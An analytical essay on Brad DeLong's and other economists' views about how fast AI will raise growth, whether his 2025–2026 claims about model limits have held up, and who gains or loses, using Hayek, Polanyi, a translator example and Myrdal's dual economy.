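Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, explains why AI might take decades to speed up the whole economy. *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future") (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks depend on one another, so the slow ones still left to people hold back the fast ones done by machines.

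A simple example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a research project consists of fixed tasks, AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If AI does half the work, research speeds up twofold. At 90% it speeds up tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. The formula suggests that early progress in automating research would have modest effects, and that automating the last few tasks would have much larger ones.

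The links after research can be weak too. In a post of June 8, 2026, which Personal Learnings summarizes, DeLong wrote that AI had helped programmers produce about 300% more files but only about 30% more finished releases, and that the additional apps brought no additional downloads.

National statistics do not show a break either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), by Federal Reserve staff economists, finds that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth and attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The economists did most of this work in June, before the autumn's results, but those results would hardly have reached the productivity figures yet.

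McCrory expects more. In the Harvard discussion, as 赵 reports, he estimated that current models, used as people now use them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual American labor productivity growth. Firms must first spend money reorganizing their data and work before they see any return. If the gains spread over a decade, growth would return to roughly its pace in the late 1990s boom, well within the range of DeLong's long century. But the estimate leaves out better models, which Korinek's argument depends on.

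### Which of DeLong's claims still stand

The autumn's results overtake much of what DeLong wrote about the limits of the models. In April 2025 he described them as summarizing what humans typically say, but no human had ever said how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A model may still pick its next word by interpolation, but that has turned out to be a bad guide to what a long series of such choices can accomplish. The results also overtake his November 2025 post, which, as summarized by Personal Learnings, described the models as "supersummarizers" that stayed brittle on long tasks. Farrell and colleagues made a related mistake when they wrote that scaling would not turn large models into anything like intelligent agents. Through some mixture of scale and new training methods, the models now complete far more work on their own than they could then.

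In the spring of 2026, DeLong still called the everyday value of AI "narrow and incremental" in *Rashomon-AI*. His test case was Chad Orzel, a physicist who is comfortable with code and likes to try new tools. Orzel asked a chatbot to organize about 150 rows of survey answers, and twice it invented the names and comments. A later attempt worked, with errors along the way, but for work on budgets and staffing he would still have had to check every number. DeLong reasoned that if AI were already a general aid to expert work, people like Orzel would have reorganized their working lives around it, but Orzel had not.

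One physicist's administrative chores were always weak evidence for a claim about experts in general. By November, many mathematicians and some economists were describing something very different. DeLong did warn that he could offer "no warranty" for his views, and recalled that he had once wrongly expected Uber to collapse.

Some of his advice has held up much better. In October 2025 he recommended using AI "where feedback is tight and stakes local," and in June 2026 he argued that reliable results come from the tests and tools around a model. Lean is an extreme case of tight feedback, because it rejects any proof with a gap. His prediction that AI would have little effect on measured GDP in the short run has also held up so far.

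DeLong's historical account still holds almost entirely, because nothing a model proves in 2026 changes the evidence that growth accelerated around 1870 or that new technology needs firms and markets to spread. The idea of a collective intelligence also holds, since Claude's proof drew on more than 150 years of other people's mathematics. But DeLong thought of LLMs as a way for people to read the anthology of human knowledge, and LLMs now also add to it.

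The latest posts in Personal Learnings' digest date from mid-June 2026, before all of this, and they show some softening but no reversal. On June 1, DeLong described daily Latin lessons with a model that he found very effective. Three days later, he suggested that an expert using an LLM could in principle learn more than a careful reader with a book. He still held that the models are mimics, and explained both by arguing that much human understanding is mimicry too.

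### What a break would look like in H

In DeLong's terms, a break would mean that H grows far faster than 2% a year and keeps doing so. A few years of faster growth would not be enough, nor would a single large jump followed by a return to the old pace, which is the pattern of an ordinary wave.

One possible threshold for a break is growth of 5% a year. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. If world income per person grew that fast, H would grow at least as fast, so long as population did not shrink. Another possible threshold is growth in H of about 10% a year, which would be a jump as large in proportion as the one around 1870.

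| Growth of H per year | Time to double | Increase over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the pace since 1870 | 35 years | 1.8-fold |
| 5%, Jones's threshold | 14 years | 4.5-fold |
| 10%, a second jump like 1870's | 7 years | 20-fold |

Growth of 5% would also break DeLong's rule that each generation remakes about a fifth of the economy. In his October 2025 lecture, the leading sector improves by 5.4% a year and the rest of the economy by 0.8%. At those rates, and with constant spending shares, overall growth reaches 5% only when about 91% of the economy improves at the leading sector's pace, so AI would have to transform nursing, construction and transport about as fast as it transforms programming.

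H would be slow to show any of this. DeLong has given its current value as both 23 and 27, which differ by about 17%. If growth rose from 2% to 5% tomorrow, H would take more than five years to rise 17% above its old path. So even if the research results of 2026 are the start of a break, it might not be visible in DeLong's index until the early 2030s.

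## Who gains from AI: Hayek's market and Polanyi's rights

DeLong's index H uses average income, so it would rise by the same amount whether AI's gains went to everyone or to the owners of a few companies. In *Slouching Towards Utopia*, he uses Hayek and Polanyi to examine how economic gains are divided. He has since used Hayek's view of markets to explain what LLMs are. But he mentions neither man in his posts on the AI boom and its winners, so using their ideas to explain who gains and loses from AI extends his argument.

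### A translator's fee collapses

In an invented example, a freelance translator does 40 documents a year at $1,500 each and earns $60,000. An AI service then offers equally good translations for $15 each, just enough to cover its costs, and the translator has to take other work at $35,000 a year. A thousand people who would never have paid $1,500 now each buy a translation worth $100 to them.

| Who | Change per year |
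|---|---|
| The 40 old customers, who each save $1,485 | +$59,400 |
| The 1,000 new readers, who each gain $85 | +$85,000 |
| The translator | −$25,000 |
| Everyone together | +$119,400 |

Hayek argued that prices coordinate people without any official having to know everyone's circumstances. The old fee reflected how few people could do the work, and no official needed to know that or which 1,000 people wanted something translated. When the machine made the skill plentiful, the lower price encouraged readers to order more and the translator to look for work that machines do badly. A government that held the fee at $1,500 would remove both incentives, and the new readers would go without. Hayek therefore denied that incomes should follow merit. He accepted a minimum income for people who could not support themselves, but not a right to keep one's former economic position.

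DeLong agrees with much of this. In a November 2025 post, as Personal Learnings summarizes it, he sides with Hayek in treating secure property as the foundation of other freedoms. But in a lecture that July, he limited the argument from scattered knowledge to goods that only one person can use at a time and that a seller can withhold from people who don't pay. An hour of a translator's time fits that description much better than a trained model does. He also noted that the argument doesn't settle questions of distribution.

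The gainers in the table could pay the translator the full $25,000 and still be $119,400 ahead. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. According to Personal Learnings' summary of his April 2026 essay on Hicks, DeLong complains that this test was used to justify disruptive market reforms, but the compensation was never paid.

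The translator cannot demand it, either, because property rights are the only rights that count in a market. The translator's main asset was a skill, and its price has collapsed. Old translations may have helped train the model, but they bring in money only if the law lets their owners charge for that use. So market outcomes depend partly on a legal decision made before trading starts.

Polanyi objected that labor is not really a product, because people don't produce it for sale as they produce cloth, and when its price falls, the worker's life changes too. The translator had all three of what DeLong calls Polanyian rights: a community of clients and colleagues, an income that seemed to fit years of study, and an occupation that looked secure. DeLong adds that people resent a market that treats equals unequally or unequals equally. A dentist who studied just as long as the translator still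 has a full income, while a beginner with a chatbot now produces the same pages as a veteran translator.

When enough grievances of this kind build up, they become political. In notes to a podcast about the book, DeLong writes that if the market starts destroying society, "society will react by trying to destroy the market order." That reaction may be unwise or aimed at the wrong target. The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation*, which applies Polanyi to new technology, predicts counter-movements that are "sometimes progressive, often illiberal."

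### Why users might keep most of the gains

DeLong (2025), in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, predicts that companies selling access to their own LLMs will be poor businesses, because their running costs are high and rivals soon match whatever they invent. They also compete with companies that don't need to profit from AI. Google, Facebook and Amazon hold monopolies in search, social networking and online shopping, and DeLong thinks they will spend whatever it takes, and even give AI away, to stop a newcomer from earning enough with a chatbot to attack one of those monopolies.

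DeLong compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Netscape, which hoped in the late 1990s to make the web browser so important that Windows would hardly matter. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and kept its profits from Windows and Office. DeLong sees no better path for OpenAI or Anthropic to become a highly profitable platform monopolist than Netscape had.

The companies that supply the boom do well whoever wins. DeLong lists the chip businesses Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. In a June 2026 post that Personal Learnings summarizes, he adds electric utilities. He also argues there that a model maker can never become like an ordinary software firm, because every answer it sells uses costly computing.

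Users get much of the rest. DeLong expects a crash like the one in 2000, if shareholders rather than lenders have paid for most of the construction. It would leave behind better power grids, cheap secondhand computing and a lot of free code, whose value would spread "broadly and equitably." He says he could be wrong, but does not see how he could be "far wrong."

DeLong (2026) makes the broader argument in *Paul Krugman, Cui Bono from the Coming of the Bio-Info Tech-Attention Economy*. The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Luis Garicano argued that America's lead in technology was widening its advantage over Europe in wages and profits. Paul Krugman replied with a puzzle about the Netherlands. Dutch and American workers now produce about the same per hour at current prices, yet American productivity has grown much faster for a generation. Projecting those growth rates backward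 implies that the Dutch used to be about 25% more productive than Americans, which nobody believes.

Krugman's model, as Personal Learnings reports it, resolves the puzzle. Suppose America and Europe are the same size, people in both spend a share τ of their income on technology, and America makes all of it. Technology is then a share 2τ of American output. If productivity in technology grows at rate ρ and nothing else improves, measured growth is 2τρ in America and zero in Europe. But the price of technology falls, so living standards rise by τρ in both places. With τ at 10% and ρ at 5%, America's measured growth is 1% a year, while living standards rise by 0.5% a year in both America and Europe.

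In the model, all gains go to buyers, but real companies pass gains on only when they have to. DeLong notes that since 1870 the gains from producing raw materials more efficiently have gone overwhelmingly to users, while those from manufacturing have gone to producers. Technology alone doesn't determine who gains. He thinks the gains from information technology have mostly gone to users, but says of the American lead, "Profits are a different story, and that I will give you."

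### How the forecast was holding up by mid-2026

The chip suppliers have the clearest profits. In an August 2025 post that Personal Learnings summarizes, DeLong put Nvidia's margins on its AI chips at 70 to 75%, so competition had not yet forced prices down to costs.

The evidence is mixed for model makers. In April 2026, according to the same digest, DeLong wrote that OpenAI was still losing money on the cloud computing that runs its models. In May he discussed Anthropic's deal to rent a whole data center with 220,000 AI chips from Elon Musk's companies, and took it as a sign that the leading labs were badly short of computing power. All this roughly fits his earlier description of money passing through the model maker to its suppliers.

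But a shortage of computing power also suggests strong demand for something that, if the Netscape analogy held, customers would be getting free from Google. The analogy seems to fit casual users better than businesses. DeLong had already quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson's view that most consumers won't pay for AI but companies will pay for software that makes their employees more productive. By May 2026, according to Personal Learnings' summary of another post, DeLong saw Anthropic as the one company with a product that people eagerly paid for at scale. The bust he expects may still come, but competition from free products has not prevented Anthropic from finding paying customers.

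Wages are a declining share of American national income and corporate profits a growing one, according to a Wall Street Journal column by Greg Ip that Krugman (2026) discusses in *The New Inequality*. This shift makes "equitably" hard to defend, because even if everyone gets the same chatbot, the income from owning the companies behind it goes to far fewer people. Krugman also points to this concentrated ownership of capital. The shift does not refute DeLong on user surplus, since national income leaves out whatever a free service is worth beyond its price, and it does not show that AI is to blame.

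Free services may also take more from users than they appear to. In *Abundance, Dislocation, & the Fight to Focus Our Attention*, DeLong (2025) expects AI to help many people with complex reasoning, and expects media and advertising companies to use the same tools to capture more of their attention. He proposes that people build their own AI tools to guard against this.

### Why cheap translations do not settle the claim

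The translator is also a reader, and now gets translations almost free. If this is worth the same $85 a year that each new reader gains, it makes up for about 0.3% of the lost $25,000. A thousand small gains can easily add up to more than one large loss, but the complaint of the person who bears the loss still deserves an answer.

DeLong argues in his history that the main economic beneficiaries of American cotton slavery were the people who bought cheap cloth, not the slave owners. Nothing AI has done to translators is remotely comparable to slavery. But if he is right, an enormous wrong can benefit a great many people, so showing that AI's users gained does not by itself answer a claim of injustice.

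Even if people received money, it might not be enough. In *The Permanent Problem of the Human Race* (March 2026), DeLong discusses the journalist Matt Yglesias's observation that unemployed people become much happier when they reach retirement age, although they still have no work. A pension may explain part of the improvement. DeLong attributes it to having a respectable answer when asked what they do, and concludes that what matters is "to have a valued social identity." He also cites Keynes, who judged in 1930 that most of the idle rich, who had income without duties or ties, had "failed disastrously" at living well.

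A Polanyian claim can still be bad. Holding the translator's fee at $1,500 would take $85,000 of benefit from readers who could never have afforded that fee. Some claims also depend on other people's subordination. In a December 2025 post that Personal Learnings summarizes, DeLong discusses the grievance that a single male earner can no longer support a middle-class family as in the 1950s. People sincerely feel this loss, but much of what they miss depended on women having few other choices. Polanyi helps predict that people will be angry, but somebody still has to judge which of their claims to honor.

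Local opposition to data centers may be an example of Polanyian pushback, though DeLong does not interpret it that way. Many residents want a say over what becomes of their communities, and having free chatbots has not changed their minds. But data centers used more than 4% of American electricity in 2024, by the figures DeLong cites, and opponents commonly complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Economists can explain these complaints without Polanyi, as costs that a business imposes on its neighbors without paying for them, so the opposition is weak evidence about how people will respond to losing an occupation.

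### Sweden or South Africa?

In *READING*, DeLong (2026) returns to *Challenge to Affluence*, a 1963 book in which the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal warned that technology was dividing America in two. Large firms wanted educated workers and screened applicants by their credentials, so educated people worked overtime while others could find no job. Myrdal feared a "dual economy" in which those outside the productive core would bid down one another's wages for odd jobs.

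Sweden had the same machines but maintained full employment, so firms automated because workers were scarce, and the state paid for people to retrain and move. In DeLong's telling, a powerful union and cooperative employers would find something for everyone to do, retraining the middle-aged and pensioning off the old.

Myrdal's forecast failed almost at once, because the American economy boomed for the rest of the decade. DeLong thinks the underlying fear may have been early rather than wrong, and he points to present-day South Africa as an example. Its modern, globally connected core pays very well but employs few people. The top tenth receive about 70% of pre-tax income, and unemployment is over 30%. Taxes and public services reduce inequality a great deal, but the economy keeps recreating it because the core doesn't need most people's labor. DeLong ends by asking whether "Sweden or South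 Africa?" is the choice America faces in the new economy.

The comparison needs a large adjustment for AI because Myrdal worried about people without much schooling, and education was a large part of his remedy. DeLong now thinks knowledge workers are the ones threatened by AI, so sending more people to university would not obviously help. In *Rashomon-AI*, DeLong bet that AI agents would mostly strengthen managers who were already powerful, in work that is easy to codify. He took Thompson to be imagining a future in which a small technical elite does all the useful thinking while everyone else competes for jobs as janitors and home health aides. That would be a dual economy with many graduates outside the elite.

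DeLong has no single program for avoiding this, but Personal Learnings' digest contains several pieces of one:

- **Keep labor scarce.** Since 1960, median pay has had only three sustained rises, before 1968, in 1995–2000 and in 2013–2022, all in very tight labor markets.
- **Strengthen unions.** DeLong argues that factory jobs were good in the mid-twentieth century because of unions and labor policy, since the work itself was bad.
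- **Tie help to opportunity.** After trials of unconditional cash gave disappointing results, he favored wage subsidies, health care, food aid and support for children.

The March post adds that society needs more roles that command respect, beyond schooling, raising children and retirement. This remedy comes closest to replacing what the translator has lost, but it is also the vaguest, because DeLong doesn't name any such roles. A tight labor market is the most practical remedy, but it guarantees only that there is a job somewhere, which may not resemble the old one.

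DeLong doubts whether the Swedish answer is available. According to the Personal Learnings summary of his Hicks lecture, he describes the postwar settlement as a lucky product of Franklin Roosevelt, the Depression and the war. In the December 2025 post on attention, he judged that society was handling the present disruption "moderately badly," better than in the early twentieth century but worse than in the postwar decades.

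### Too much faith in innovation?

Jacobin's *Brad DeLong's Long March Through the 20th Century*, a review from the socialist left, argues that DeLong's faith in capitalism's innovations undermines his attempt to make sense of the era. This criticism of the book goes too far, because the book is mainly about how innovation failed to produce a good society.

The complaint has more force against his writing on AI. He relies on rivalry among monopolists to spread the benefits, and the rivalry may not last. Microsoft had much less reason to improve Internet Explorer once Netscape was beaten. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that today's extreme inequality of wealth and political power will magnify the harm AI does.

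DeLong's best defense is that he doesn't need to trust anyone's intentions. If Google gives AI away to protect its search business, users benefit whatever its motives, and anyone can check whether prices are falling. He also treats cheap services as only part of what people need. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, his March 2026 essay on coal and horses concludes that distribution and institutions, rather than technology, limit the AI transition. But unions, tight labor markets and better-designed transfers would still leave the same companies deciding what kind of AI to build. Merchant had already faulted DeLong's history for neglecting who makes such choices.
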